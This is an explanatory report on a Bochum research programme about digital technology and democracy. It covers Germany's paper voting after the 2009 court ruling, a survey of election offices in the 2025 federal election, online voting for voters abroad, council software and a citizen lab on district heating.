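# Digital Democratic Innovations: the democracy research programme at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Bochum

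## What is the programme, and what does it set out to learn?

Digital Democratic Innovations (DDI) is a research programme on how digital technology changes democracy. It belongs to the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), a publicly funded institute in Bochum, in the Ruhr region of western Germany. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, also abbreviated CAIS, is a separate organisation. The political scientist Christoph Bieber has led the programme since it began in October 2021. His team studies elections, local government and smart cities, which use sensors, data and networked services to run or plan their infrastructure. It has also written about how governments could regulate artificial intelligence.

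### The institute

CAIS began in early 2017 as a college for visiting scholars, who came to Bochum for up to six months to work on their own projects. (*Fully Funded Research Sabbaticals at CAIS in Bochum*, a notice from the regional university alliance UA Ruhr, dates the founding to November 2016.) In April 2021 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia took on its long-term funding, and CAIS began to build up its own research alongside the fellowships. According to CAIS's press release *Upgrade für die Digitalisierungsforschung* (2021), the plan was for an institute with seven professorships, four research programmes and more than 60 staff, with funding of €2.1 million in 2021 and €6 million a year from 2024. Two academic directors, one from the social sciences and one from computer science, would run it.

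Nine institutions are shareholders in CAIS. Six are universities: Bochum, Duisburg-Essen, Düsseldorf, Münster, Wuppertal and TU Dortmund, which CAIS (2025) announced as a shareholder in July 2025. The other three are the Grimme Institute, which works on media, and two members of Germany's Leibniz network of research institutes, GESIS for the social sciences and RWI for economics.

Each research programme lasts five years. According to CAIS's *Research at a glance*, this fixed term lets the institute react to social and technical change. A unit called the Research Incubator looks for topics by alternately collecting ideas and narrowing them down, using surveys, expert roundtables, citizen science and Delphi studies (repeated rounds of questionnaires in which experts can revise their answers after seeing those of others). By May 2021 this process had produced four questions. The first to be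 taken up was on democracy, and the others were on AI in education, digital technology and climate change, and AI for the common good.

A fixed term especially limits research on elections, because they are rare. The programme started the month after Germany's 2021 federal election, so in five years the team had only one federal election to observe, the early one in February 2025.

### Bieber and his team

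Bieber has worked on politics and the internet for more than two decades. Since 2000, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Christoph Bieber*, he has been one of the heads of politik-digital, the association behind an online platform of the same name. In May 2011 he took up a professorship in ethics in political management and society at the University of Duisburg-Essen, funded by a private foundation. In 2013 he joined the broadcasting council of WDR, a public television and radio broadcaster. His publications deal with what online communication does for politicians, with special attention to the United States. He drew on the United States again in the programme, where he used California's rules for voting machines as a possible model for governing AI.

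Bieber had ties to CAIS before 2021. He was seconded there in 2018, according to *Christoph Bieber*, a profile by VATMH, an organisation that runs residencies in Los Angeles. In 2020 he and his colleague Josephine Schmitt published a chapter about the Research Incubator. CAIS (2021) announced that the University of Duisburg-Essen would give him five years' leave for the programme.

Anne Goldmann joined as a research associate in November 2021 and works on AI governance. The publication list in CAIS's *Prof. Dr. Christoph Bieber* includes a 2021 policy paper in which she and Bieber treat AI as something for governments to steer, and a 2023 chapter whose German title translates roughly as "Elections are just an algorithm too". That comparison may be part of why one small team covers both AI and elections. Like an algorithm, an election turns many inputs into a result by fixed rules, and the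 losers have to be able to trust the procedure.

Aryan Shooshtari works on election administration and urban energy policy. He wrote a chapter on the 2025 federal election with Bieber and Goldmann, which CAIS's *Organisatorische Herausforderungen der Bundestagswahl 2025* (2026) introduces, and co-authored a study of who has a stake in Germany's switch to cleaner heating. Anouk Cenan and Jana Baum contributed to a 2025 chapter on the uncertain future of smart cities. Baum is also interested in philosophical questions about AI, and CAIS released a podcast episode with her on the topic.

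### The question and the terms

CAIS's *Research program* gives the guiding question as "How are political decision-making and social participation changing under the conditions of digitalization?" The question dates from the pandemic, when bans on contact had pushed party conventions and protests partly or wholly online. Politicians often prepared decisions by video conference, and some bodies also made them with digital tools. Bieber's team started from the assumption that people have always used whatever technology they had to take part in politics and make binding decisions, and that both activities change when the technology does. It therefore did not regard the changes during the pandemic as a break with the past.

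This report uses three terms repeatedly. A democratic innovation is a new procedure or tool meant to change how citizens take part in political decisions or how those decisions are made. The term is neutral, since an innovation can fail or do harm. Digital participation means taking part in such decisions through digital tools, for example by commenting on a city's plans on a website or voting online. An algorithmic system is software that turns data into a ranking, a forecast, a text or a decision, using either rules that programmers wrote or patterns found in earlier data. CAIS's (2026) announcement of a public forum on AI in local life gives everyday examples: a chatbot answers a resident's inquiry, an algorithm sorts the local news, and a council drafts a resolution with the help of AI.

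Bieber's team frames the question around two sides, the data-oriented state and a digital civil society. The data-oriented state increasingly collects and uses data to plan and deliver its services, and takes on new activities and routines as a result. Digital civil society consists of the citizens and groups who build or use technology to secure their own self-determination and their say in politics. A digital infrastructure, partly public and partly private, connects the two, and media organisations and companies also operate on it.

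The team explains the tension with three examples. Central data stores can help the state anticipate needs and plan services, but they also create a risk of misuse and manipulation. Digital platforms give a public outlet to opinions that had none before, but they can also drive people further apart. A smart city may offer easier transport and new options for urban life, but it may equally be used for surveillance.

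Unequal access complicates all of these, because many people lack the connection, media knowledge or skills to join in. When the programme started, Bieber said that digital tools can give a voice to people who otherwise go unheard, but that modern forms of negotiation still leave out the concerns of many others. The same tool can do both. For example, a consultation website might double the number of residents who comment on a building plan, yet widen the gap between those who comment and those who never do, if the new commenters were all already confident online. Counting participants alone would miss this gap, so researchers have to compare the people who took part with those who did not.

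The research design is more a list of topics than a set of hypotheses, and none of the examples comes with a prediction about which effect will prevail, or where. The programme's theme is the tension between state and citizens. It recognises that some of the infrastructure is private, but treats companies as part of the setting in which state and citizens meet, although a firm that runs a platform or supplies a city's software can shape what both are able to do.

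### Objectives, fields and methods

Bieber's team set itself three objectives. The first was to learn more precisely how digital decisions affect political organisations and processes, and to use this to contribute to the theory of how representative democracy changes. The second was to find spaces and tools that could support new kinds of digital participation and the use of technology for the common good. The third was to trace how the data-oriented state and digital civil society influence each other, and to use this to develop a digital ethics, an account of how politics should be conducted in a data-rich society.

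These aims require different kinds of evidence. To learn how a digital procedure affects a council or a party, researchers need to compare the same body before and after the change, or similar bodies with and without it. To find promising tools, a good survey of existing ones may be enough. Developing an ethics requires arguments about values. The phrase "digital decisions" could also cover a party vote held online, a council meeting by video, or a choice that officials base on an algorithm's output, and there is little reason to expect these to have the same effects.

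The programme was meant to base its research on two empirical fields: the development and use of online voting and elections, and the political and social effects of smart city projects. CAIS still described it this way in 2026, but the team has covered a wider range of subjects, with a somewhat different emphasis. Germany still votes on paper, and the chapter on the 2025 election is about the work of the officials who organise voting. Other studies deal with the software that local councils use for their papers and decisions.

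The programme's plan included two interdisciplinary working groups whose make-up could change as the work went on. CAIS also promised to use less common methods, including data donation and citizen science. In data donation, people give researchers a copy of data about themselves, such as their history on a platform. In citizen science, members of the public help do the research. Bieber said he was seeking cooperation from the start with the smart city managers of Bochum, Krefeld, Gelsenkirchen and other cities in the Ruhr.

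The most ambitious item was a "real laboratory" (*Reallabor* in German). CAIS's *Shaping the Digital Transformation*, a booklet about the institute, explains how such a lab should work. Researchers design it together with partners from business, politics, education or civil society, try to solve a problem the partners actually have, then evaluate how well the solution worked. The booklet contrasts this with ordinary laboratory and field experiments, and lists digital citizen participation and algorithm-supported decision-making as possible uses.

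Testing a tool in a real town hall can reveal problems that no simulation would have turned up, but it makes cause and effect harder to establish. A city that volunteers for a project is probably keener on digital tools than its neighbours, and its staff get help that other cities would have to do without. The researchers also have to evaluate something they helped to build. A real laboratory can show that a tool is workable in one place, but finding out whether it would improve participation elsewhere requires the kind of comparison that the team's first objective already calls for.

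### Where the programme stands in late 2026

The planned five years ended in autumn 2026. *Prof. Dr. Christoph Bieber*, a profile from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, also lists him as leading the group until 2026. CAIS does not appear to have said publicly what happens next. In July, CAIS still called Bieber head of the programme in *Event on the Future of Digital Citizen Participation* (2026), an invitation to a meeting with local officials and civil society groups in Oberhausen on 4 September. On the day of that meeting, the institute's website still listed the programme beside three others in the menu above *Wie könnten Rechenzentren dem Gemeinwohl dienen?* (2026), a notice about a workshop on data centres. This is weak evidence that the programme was still running, since institutes often leave finished projects online. The news items that CAIS posted between 15 September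 and 1 October mention no end, extension or successor. Most likely, the programme has reached the end of its planned term and CAIS has yet to announce a decision.

Of two other CAIS ventures on related subjects, the closer in theme is Transformation of Digital Democratic Discourses, or T3D, a newer programme under Christiane Eilders and the institute's scientific director, Tim Majchrzak. According to CAIS's *Research Program* page on T3D, the work concerns polarisation, misinformation and the effect of AI on public debate. Its researchers study how people argue, while Bieber's team has mostly looked at how they vote, govern and administer. The two groups do talk to each other, and in March 2026 Majchrzak and Bieber spoke together to the digitalisation working group of the state's association of cities (CAIS, 2026).

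The other is a joint professorship with TU Dortmund, open for applications until 24 December 2025, whose holder will take leave from the university to lead a CAIS research programme. CAIS's *Professorship "Digital Transformation in Work and Society"* lists participation, chiefly at work, among the possible topics, along with inequality and the conditions of platform labour. CAIS calls neither venture a successor to Bieber's programme, and neither is about elections or local councils. If the programme lapses, there is no other obvious place at the institute to study those two subjects.

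CAIS has also moved to strengthen its links with lawmakers. In July 2026 it advertised a full-time, permanent post for a researcher with a doctorate, who would spend half the time on policy advice and half on research, including raising outside money for it. According to the advertisement, *Wissenschaftliche Politikberatung & Forschung (all genders)* (2026), the researcher will write policy briefs, hold expert discussions, contribute the institute's expertise to legislation, and cultivate contacts with ministries, parliamentary groups and committees at state, federal and EU level. The researcher will also set up a system for following political developments, to identify where CAIS's research might be useful, and will prepare colleagues for meetings with politicians. Applications closed on 30 August, with interviews due in late September.

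The post serves the whole institute as part of its science communication team, so it does not continue Bieber's programme, but it might make a considerable difference to how the programme's results are used. Bieber has done much of this outreach in person, including a panel on AI in public administration at a national congress in March 2026 and a symposium at a federal ministry in January. A research group that runs for five years can publish a finding about election offices and disband before a parliament takes up the relevant law, while someone on a permanent contract could still be there to present the finding.

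## Why does Germany still vote on paper, and what did the 2025 election reveal?

Germany still votes on paper because the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 3 March 2009 that the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election had violated the constitution. About two million Germans had voted on them. The court did not forbid electronic voting, but it set a condition that those machines could not meet, and no federal election has used voting machines since.

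### The ruling on voting computers

West Germany allowed mechanical vote counters from 1961. They never became common, because they were expensive to buy, move and store, saved little time, and often could not handle a long list of candidates. In 1997 the Dutch company Nedap applied for approval of an electronic model. After a trial in Cologne, the interior ministry rewrote its rules in 1999 to allow computerised voting machines. By 2005, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, voters in five states were using Nedap machines.

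Voters using a Nedap machine pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper, guided by a small display. The machine stored the votes only on a removable memory module, added them up after the polls closed, and could print the totals. Polling staff could see that another person had voted, but could not check that the machine had recorded the vote correctly. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines, but the ministry refused to give the test reports to members of the public who asked for them, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

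Two complainants challenged the election. The court reasoned that elections are a joint concern of all citizens, so any citizen must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It also worried that one change to a program could alter every vote on a machine, or on all the machines that run it, whereas falsifying paper ballots takes considerable effort and will probably be detected.

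The court then rejected most of the usual substitutes for a public check. It held that official testing, seals and secure storage are not enough by themselves, and that publishing the source code adds little because only specialists can judge it. It also gave little weight to speed, since hand counts already produce a preliminary result within hours.

The judges struck down the ministry's regulation but left in place the law that permits voting machines, so the government could have written new rules. Some designs could meet the court's requirements. A machine could print a record of the vote for the voter to inspect, and officials could keep the paper for a recount. Voters could also mark an ordinary ballot with a digital pen, or officials could scan it afterwards. But towns had bought the machines to get faster results, save money and need fewer volunteers, and handling paper as well would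 remove much of that advantage. This is probably why the ruling ended electronic voting in practice.

The court did not order a new election because it saw no sign that any machine had failed or that anyone had tampered with one. It also reaffirmed an exception for postal voting, which is lawful because it allows more people to take part, even though nobody can watch a postal voter fill in a ballot. The court found no comparable benefit in voting computers.

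### Who runs a federal election?

Many countries have an electoral management body, an authority that organises or supervises elections. Germany divides this work among several levels, as a graphic from the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (Federal Agency for Civic Education, 2025) shows. The Federal Returning Officer prepares the election nationally, publishes the preliminary result and chairs the Federal Electoral Committee. The committee decides which parties may stand and establishes the final result. Its other members are two federal judges and eight nominees of the parliamentary groups. State and constituency officials and their committees approve party lists and local candidates.

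Municipalities do most of the work that voters see. They find rooms and volunteers, keep the voter rolls and send out postal ballots. They usually also commission the printing, but there are no uniform rules, and some states, including Bavaria and Hesse, arrange it centrally. According to CAIS's *Organisational Challenges of the 2025 Federal Election* (2026), federal bodies set norms and supervise the election, while municipalities carry it out. Bieber, Shooshtari and Goldmann start their chapter on the 2025 election from this split.

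Bieber argues that the lack of a standing electoral authority makes innovation unlikely. This is plausible because the Returning Officer does not run polling stations, and a single town has little reason to pay to develop a procedure that would only be worthwhile if thousands of others adopted it.

The Nedap machines are a partial counterexample, because a manufacturer, a ministry and individual towns introduced them without any such authority. *E-Voting* (Ehrenberg-Silies, Busch-Heizmann and Lüddecke, 2023), a study for the German parliament's technology assessment office, describes Norway's more centralised approach. A Norwegian ministry built election software, offered it to every municipality, and tested internet voting in ten of them in 2011 and twelve in 2013. It stopped the trials in 2014 for lack of political support, although more than 90% of the public had approved of them. A central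 body probably makes it easier to start an experiment, but it cannot provide the political agreement needed to continue it.

### What the municipalities reported

Germany's governing coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024, and the election was held on 23 February 2025, seven months early. The period for postal voting, normally four to six weeks, can shrink to about two in a snap election. Berlin's returning officer, Stephan Bröchler, had warned politicians not to rush into setting a date, saying he did not want to have to repeat the vote.

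Bieber's team revised its plans for the year and surveyed municipal election offices online. The design and results are in the Schader-Stiftung's *Herausforderungen der Wahlorganisation zur Bundestagswahl 2025*, the slides of a talk Bieber and Shooshtari gave in Darmstadt in May 2025. The team first tested the survey by approaching 13 municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia directly, then contacted the German Association of Towns and Municipalities and its state branches to reach the rest. The survey ran from 7 February to 28 March, drew 429 participants, and asked about volunteers and rooms, money, communication and the greatest challenges.

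Most offices reported no difficulty finding polling stations (385 of the 419 that answered, or 92%) or enough poll workers (365 of 418, or 87%). However, the election fell in carnival season, and one municipality had to put six of its seven polling stations in rooms it did not normally use. Only 78 of 410 offices (19%) said the early date had caused extra costs.

The question about the greatest challenge allowed several answers, and postal voting came well ahead.

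| Challenge in preparing the election | Offices naming it | Share of all 429 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out postal voting | 301 | 70% |
| Providing ballot papers and other documents | 209 | 49% |
| Extra financial or staffing burden | 158 | 37% |
| Communicating with voters | 151 | 35% |
| Recruiting poll workers | 86 | 20% |
| Providing polling stations | 18 | 4% |

The shares are minimums, since some participants may have skipped the question. Recruitment is more of a burden than the earlier answers suggest. Only 31 offices had said they struggled to find enough people, but 86 named recruitment as a challenge. Most offices seem to have found enough people, but with some effort.

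According to the written comments about this burden, some councils had their own staff deliver postal ballots because they did not trust the post to be quick enough. Others paid for express or registered letters abroad, and at least one got no refund. In one small municipality, the only official responsible for elections was away on a training course throughout the preparations.

Germany has roughly 11,000 municipalities, so the survey covered about 4% of them. In a random sample of this size, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of four to five percentage points. But the sample was not random, because offices chose whether to respond. Those that had suffered most may have been more eager to complain, or too busy to answer. The survey also counts a village and a large city equally. Of the 396 offices that gave their size, 261 described themselves as small municipalities and only 24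 as large cities, so the results reflect the typical town hall more than the typical voter.

Even so, the wide gap between postal voting and polling stations is unlikely to be explained by who happened to reply. The survey cannot establish how much of the burden came from the early date, because there is no matching survey of a regular election. Postal voting is a large job in any year. It accounted for 37% of votes in 2025 and 47.3% in the pandemic election of 2021, according to official figures cited in *Von der Urnenwahl zur Briefwahl* (Galla, Jacobi and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right party AfD.

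### A ballot sent abroad

One respondent wrote that postal voting had hardly been possible for Germans abroad, because the post took too long for the shortened deadlines. Suppose, for example, that a German citizen living in Chicago applies early to a municipality in Germany to join its voter roll and vote by post. The municipality cannot send the ballot until the candidates have been approved and the papers printed. The Federal Returning Officer (Bundeswahlleiterin) expected election offices to hand the papers for early applicants to the postal services by Monday, 10 February.

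Brussels Signal's *Doubts emerge over the integrity of German election results* (2025) reports that Deutsche Post estimated six to ten business days for a standard letter to the United States. At best, the ballot would reach Chicago on Tuesday 18 February. If the voter posted it back the same day and the return journey was just as fast, it would arrive on Wednesday 26 February, after the deadline of 6 p.m. on Sunday 23 February. At the slower end of the estimate, the blank ballot would not reach Chicago until the day after the election. The vote could have arrived in time only if the municipality had sent its papers earlier or a private courier had carried the ballot.

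Real voters had the same experience. Germany's ambassador in London, Miguel Berger, complained on X that he had received no voting papers, and blamed tight deadlines and bureaucratic procedures. Sullivan (2025) reported in *German expats demand electoral reform after postal delays hinder voting* that Germans abroad were calling for sweeping changes in the days before the vote.

Nobody knows how many votes from Germans abroad were lost, because the government has no figures on how many of their ballots came back. Municipalities had entered 213,699 Germans abroad on their rolls by 25 February, according to a Bundestag paper. *Wahlrecht für Auslandsdeutsche faktisch außer Kraft gesetzt*, an article in the local government magazine KOMMUNAL, puts the number of eligible voters abroad at 3.5 million and says that only 3% of them voted in the previous election.

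The missing ballots could have changed the result, though this is unlikely. The party BSW fell 9,529 votes short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament. Even if none of the 213,699 registered voters abroad had managed to vote, BSW would have needed about 9.5% of their missing votes, nearly twice its national share. Better statistics on ballots from abroad would help settle such doubts.

Based on their survey, Bieber and Shooshtari prioritise on-the-spot voting offices and voting from abroad. In an on-the-spot office, a voter can request a postal ballot, fill it in and hand it over in a single visit. This avoids the post, but only for people who can get to the office, so it would not help anyone in Chicago. In the survey, 398 of 422 municipalities (94%) already offered this option, so there is probably more to gain from longer opening hours and publicity. Galla and colleagues cite a 2019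 article in which only about half of respondents knew that they could vote this way.

Consulates could do more for voters abroad. Stadt Bad Buchau's *Briefwahl Nutzung Kurierweg auch bei Auslandsurlaub* (2025), a notice from a small town in south-west Germany, explains that the Foreign Office lets voters on holiday abroad have their ballot papers sent to an embassy or consulate by official courier. Voters must arrange this with the mission beforehand, and the service covers only certain cities. It might get a ballot to Chicago sooner, but the ballot would still have to travel back to Germany.

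Letting people vote at the consulate itself would be a bigger change. Norway did this on paper for its 2011 local elections, over two months. Supervised voting protects secrecy better than filling in a ballot at home. But a German consulate would need the right ballot papers for any of 299 constituencies, and in a snap election it would have only a few days between receiving them and sending them back. Voters who live far from a consulate would gain little.

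There is also a political objection. Sebastian Hartmann, a Social Democrat on the Bundestag's electoral reform commission, discussed the problem in an interview with the Australian broadcaster SBS. The interview's headline begins *Absentee voting* and includes a warning against giving any particular group a privilege. But the present rules treat voters unequally in practice, since a ballot posted in Bochum is far more likely to arrive on time than one posted in Buenos Aires.

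### The case for and against online voting

Online voting would solve the Chicago problem because voters could see the ballot as soon as officials had approved it and could vote until the polls closed. Ehrenberg-Silies and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts and examined Estonia, Switzerland and Norway, acknowledge this advantage. They found that eight of the 14 countries with some form of internet voting offer it to citizens abroad. The Swiss trials raised turnout among citizens living abroad, but not in general.

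Their first objections concern secrecy. As with a postal ballot, nobody can ensure that an online voter is alone. Attackers might also read the vote on the voter's device, on its way to the server or in storage. Researchers don't yet know how to keep votes secret over the long term, when someone might break today's encryption. In Norway in 2013, a programming error left about 29,000 votes poorly encrypted, and administrators with access to the electronic ballot box might have been able to read them.

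Manipulation is the other main worry, because an attack on software could change far more votes than anyone could by tampering with postal ballots. The best available defence is end-to-end verifiability, which lets voters check that the system has recorded their own vote correctly and lets independent auditors check the count. Even then, if the system relies on codes sent by post, an insider at the printing works could copy them and vote in other people's names. Attackers could also flood the servers in the final hours and shut out everyone who had waited to vote.

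Some systems let people vote again and count only the last vote, so someone who voted under pressure can change their vote later in private. It is not clear whether German law would allow this.

Even a secure system would have to satisfy the court's 2009 ruling, which insisted on checks that need no expert knowledge. Most voters cannot follow a cryptographic proof. Ehrenberg-Silies and colleagues therefore considered online voting in federal elections unlikely in the near future, though they thought the court might one day weigh the principles differently.

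The legal case for online voting would be stronger than it was for the Nedap machines if only voters abroad could use it. The court found that the machines served no constitutional interest strong enough to outweigh public checks. Voters whose ballots cannot arrive on time lose their vote, and the court accepts postal voting because it widens access. Limiting online voting to this group would also limit the damage from an attack. It is uncertain whether the court would agree, especially if voting at consulates or longer deadlines could get paper ballots in on time.

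Researchers are also looking for ways to give online votes a paper trail. The science news service idw reports on work by Karola Marky of Ruhr University Bochum and colleagues, presented in 2024, that aims to combine the convenience of internet voting with the archive of a paper election. The court suggested something similar for voting machines, but a voter in Chicago cannot inspect a sheet of paper in Bochum and would need another way to confirm that it is correct.

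Bieber's team favours exploring digital voting. CAIS names digital voting for citizens abroad as a starting point for reform, and the Darmstadt slides suggest that the subject might suit a real laboratory. Neither the slides nor the chapter's abstract answers the objections about secrecy and manipulation, which any trial would have to address. A cautious trial could begin with elections where less is at stake. Germany tried this in May 2023, when 20 million people could vote online for the governing bodies of their health insurers. Turnout still fell. At Techniker Krankenkasse, one of the insurers, it dropped from 32.4% to 23.5%, and only a tenth of those who voted did so online. However, those voters had a working postal alternative, so their lack of interest is weak evidence of how people who could not rely on the post would respond.

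### Informing voters, and the response in parliament

During the campaign, Bieber, Goldmann and Shooshtari also worked with the Federal Agency for Civic Education on an interactive graphic about how the election works. Readers can click through the electoral bodies, the rules for parties, the logistics and polling day. The most useful part follows a ballot from printing to counting, with ordinary and postal voting side by side, and shows that printing errors are harder to correct when deadlines are short. According to CAIS's *Infographic on the federal election 2025* (2025), the graphic went online on 21 February, two days before the election. That was too late to help voters abroad get their ballots on time, though the graphic could still explain the delay.

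CAIS called the graphic the first milestone of a larger study. The team also planned a workshop where election officials, printers, delivery firms and researchers would discuss how to modernise elections.

Parliament's most direct response so far appears to concern a petition from a German soldier stationed in the United States, whose ballot arrived too late to send back by post. The soldier proposed a digital vote organised through embassies and similar bodies. The Bundestag's petitions committee recommended bringing the petition to the attention of the parliamentary groups and passing it to the government as material to consider in future work, without committing either to a reform.

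Meanwhile, the AfD is pushing in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Galla and colleagues asked whether postal voting has become so common that it is now unconstitutional. They cited mistakes in 2025, when offices in six states sent some voters more than one postal ballot. The party also has an interest in the matter, since only 23.5% of its voters voted by post, compared with 57.4% of voters for the CSU, the Bavarian conservatives. If parliament or the court restricted postal voting, most Germans abroad could lose their only way to vote.

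Parliament is also still working through the 1,041 formal objections it received about the election. Deutscher Bundestag's *Siebte Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2026), the seventh set of recommendations from the committee that reviews them, covered 229 in May 2026, with more to follow.

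## How are digital tools changing councils, cities and public debate?

Anouk Cenan and Bieber surveyed how local authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia use digital council systems, software for managing a council's agendas, papers and decisions. Every authority in the study had one, but most of what councils do has not changed.

### Software in the council chamber

A typical system replaces a thick envelope of paper. Staff upload the invitation, agenda and background documents, and councillors, most of whom are volunteers with other jobs, read them on a tablet or laptop. After the meeting, staff add the minutes and decisions. Many systems also have a public website where residents can search everything that is not confidential.

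Cenan and Bieber published their first results on the website Urban Digital in January 2024. According to CAIS's *Digital council systems* (2024), all the municipalities had suitable software but tended to use it hesitantly. The pair presented the study that July at a political science conference in Duisburg on local elections. CAIS's *Results on digital counsil systems at the DVPW conference* (2024) reports that the 73 authorities were reluctant to introduce further digital innovations. Councils had not moved their meetings fully online.

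North Rhine-Westphalia has 396 municipalities. If the 73 authorities were a random sample, the fact that all of them have a system would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 4% of authorities in the state lack one. If they volunteered to answer, the share without a system could be higher, because an authority without the software would have had little reason to take part. "Hesitant" use is harder to interpret, since it could mean that some council members still ask for paper or that the council has never switched on the public search.

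Since 2022 the state's municipal code has allowed full councils to meet online, but only in emergencies such as a disaster or an epidemic. Committees have more freedom to let members join by video. A council that meets in person may be obeying the law, so the absence of online meetings is weak evidence that it is reluctant to meet online.

Adopting the software does not by itself change who takes part. Suppose a council is about to vote on closing a swimming pool. With a digital system, councillors get the cost estimates sooner, and residents who know where to look can read them before the vote. But the same people still speak and vote, and a swimmer who has never heard of the website learns of the closure afterwards. To change participation, the council would have to do more, such as alerting residents to decisions about their district or letting them comment on a draft resolution.

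Councils have obvious reasons not to allow public comments, which would create new work for staff and require councillors to respond to people they could previously ignore. A digital system without comments lets staff do an existing job with less printing and postage, and nobody loses power.

Cenan and Bieber also found no reason to assume a direct link between the systems and election campaigns. A searchable record of motions could help a challenger show what sitting councillors had done, but someone would have to look up the relevant motions and voters would have to be interested.

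CAIS says the study shows how digital tools influence administration and policy-making, but the results it reports are about adoption and use. Researchers could measure an effect on participation by comparing how many residents read the papers before a meeting, and how many then contact a councillor, with the same counts from before the system was introduced.

### Smart cities after the boom

Supporters of smart cities promised that sensors and networked services would cut traffic, waste and energy use, and make city life easier. CAIS's *Research in the pop-up lab* (2024) describes cities as test environments for self-driving vehicles, intelligent energy systems and automated waste and water management, with many such projects in the Ruhr.

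By 2025, Bieber and six co-authors were writing about smart cities as past their peak. *After the hype* (Hendawy, Baum and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in a book on uncertain digital futures, treats the future of the smart city as open.

*Making intelligent cities in Europe climate-neutral*, an article in the technology assessment journal TATuP, sets out two main criticisms of smart city projects. First, making and installing efficient technology uses mostly non-renewable resources and so causes more emissions than it saves, at least in the medium term. Second, the projects raise problems of data protection, fair distribution and democracy.

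The environmental criticism is too sweeping, because the net effect depends on the device. A cheap sensor that helps a utility find a leaking hot-water pipe could within weeks save more energy than it took to make, while a street full of digital screens might never do so.

The political criticism has already changed policy in some places. The article gives the example of Barcelona, a former pioneer that changed course. From 2015, a new city government put more emphasis on residents' control over their data and built Decidim, an online platform where residents could propose and debate policies. A smart city can work well technically without either. For example, traffic sensors may shorten bus journeys even if residents had no say in the routes.

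The article's remedy is to combine technical innovation with social and cultural innovation. Bieber's team tried something similar on a small scale in Bochum.

### Asking residents about heat

The Pop-Up Citizen Lab grew out of research at CAIS on the politics of smart city projects in the Ruhr. Pauline Heger, a communication scientist, and Niklas Frechen, a psychologist, designed it with the city's Smart City Innovation Unit. The lab received €170,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation and ran from May 2024 to April 2025, according to the foundation's project record, *Pop-Up Citizen Lab*. It was one of ten projects that shared about €1.9 million.

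When CAIS announced the grant, it asked what citizens thought of smart grids, traffic management systems and data dashboards. The lab later focused on heat grids, or district heating, which carry hot water from a central source to many buildings through underground pipes. Germany wants to replace oil and gas boilers with heat grids, heat pumps and other low-carbon systems.

CAIS's *Imagining Sustainable Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes how researchers set up the lab at street festivals, where people could take part without registering for a formal consultation. Participants read a short text about heat grids, then said aloud whatever came to mind while the researchers recorded them. They also sketched how they imagined a heat grid, and the team collected survey data. A sketch can reveal a misunderstanding that would not show up in a questionnaire. For example, someone who draws a separate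 boiler in every house has not understood the main idea of district heating.

Many participants expected heat grids to protect the environment, use energy efficiently and save money. They worried about missing infrastructure, an unreliable energy supply, high investment costs and a lack of competition. The concern about competition is well founded, because a building usually has at most one heat network within reach, and a household that joins cannot switch to a cheaper supplier as it could with electricity. Better information would not remove this worry, though price regulation might.

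The team concluded that the method reached a diverse group, and participants rated it positively. These results are encouraging, but people who stop at a researcher's stall are probably more curious or less rushed than those who walk past, and the team did not reach people who dislike street festivals. The information text may also have suggested some of the benefits to participants. One of the project's original questions was whether involving citizens early makes a difference. To answer it, the team would have to compare participants with similar residents who were consulted later or not at all.

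Heger, Bieber, Mennatullah Hendawy and Aryan Shooshtari then studied the lab itself. In *Co-creating urban transformation* (2025), they call it a "real-world experiment", much like the real laboratory in the programme's original plan. There was no control group. The researchers took part and observed, kept field notes, analysed documents and held informal interviews. They used the Three-Circle Model of actor involvement to map how each participant's role changed during the project.

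The three main groups were researchers, the city administration and residents. The study's central finding is that the lab worked mainly by building relationships between them. The researchers had to balance rigorous methods against accessibility, and they faced unequal power, institutional constraints and a fragmented city administration. Responsibilities and influence could shift during the project, so the study recommends flexible communication and short events to draw people in. It also describes such experiments as effective at strengthening public acceptance, but the evidence for this is weak because there was no comparison group and the organisers were studying their own project.

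Bochum's heat planning shows more clearly who holds power. In Bochum Journal's *Bochum auf dem Weg zum klimaneutralen Heizen* (2024), Elke Temme, head of the municipal utility, Stadtwerke Bochum, says the utility has a central role because it operates the electricity and district heating networks. The utility and its partners decide where to extend the pipes. Christian Knibbe, chairman of the local association of housing companies, welcomed the plan because landlords now knew which of their buildings they could connect by 2030. A festival stall lets tenants express a view but doesn't give them a vote on the plan. Their landlord usually chooses the heating system, although tenants will live with these decisions and pay for the heat.

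The lab's funding application called public acceptance of officials' decisions vital to a functioning democracy. Acceptance is worth studying, but it differs from participation. A resident who tells a researcher that they fear high prices contributes to a study, but contributes to the decision only if planners can change the plan in response. CAIS says the method can inform policymakers early, but its accounts of the lab mention no change to Bochum's plans.

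The researchers were also close to the utility whose plans they were asking about. CAIS's *How the heat transition is taking shape in Bochum* (2025) announced a public evening in March 2025, with the slogan "Simple. Clever. Heating.", at which the utility would present its plans for expanding the network and Bieber and Heger would present their findings. Appearing together makes the utility more likely to listen to the researchers, but it may also lead residents to see the research as part of the sales pitch.

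In *Co-creating Urban Transformation* (2025), its announcement of the article, CAIS says the findings will provide recommendations for Bochum and other smart city projects. There are reasons to be cautious about applying them elsewhere. In *Living labs as ‘agents for change’*, which introduces the 22 papers of the special issue in which the Bochum study appeared, Antaki, Petrescu and Marin (2026) find that the outcomes of such labs are hard to replicate in other places, that short funding periods often end the work too soon, and that most of the papers do not track effects after the lab ends. In their view, these projects influence policy mainly by changing how people define a problem, which is difficult to trace.

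The Bochum lab ran for one year. CAIS's agenda for the September 2026 meeting in Oberhausen included the question of how municipalities can preserve experience and innovation over the long term.

National policy has also changed since the lab closed. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, passed a new building law on 10 July 2026, according to the German Energy Agency's page *Redesigning buildings and local spaces*. The law abolishes the uniform requirement for heating to be at least 65% renewable, and owners may still install oil and gas systems. Cities that want more buildings on a heat grid may now have to rely more on persuasion, which would make residents' worries about cost and competition matter more than they did in 2024.

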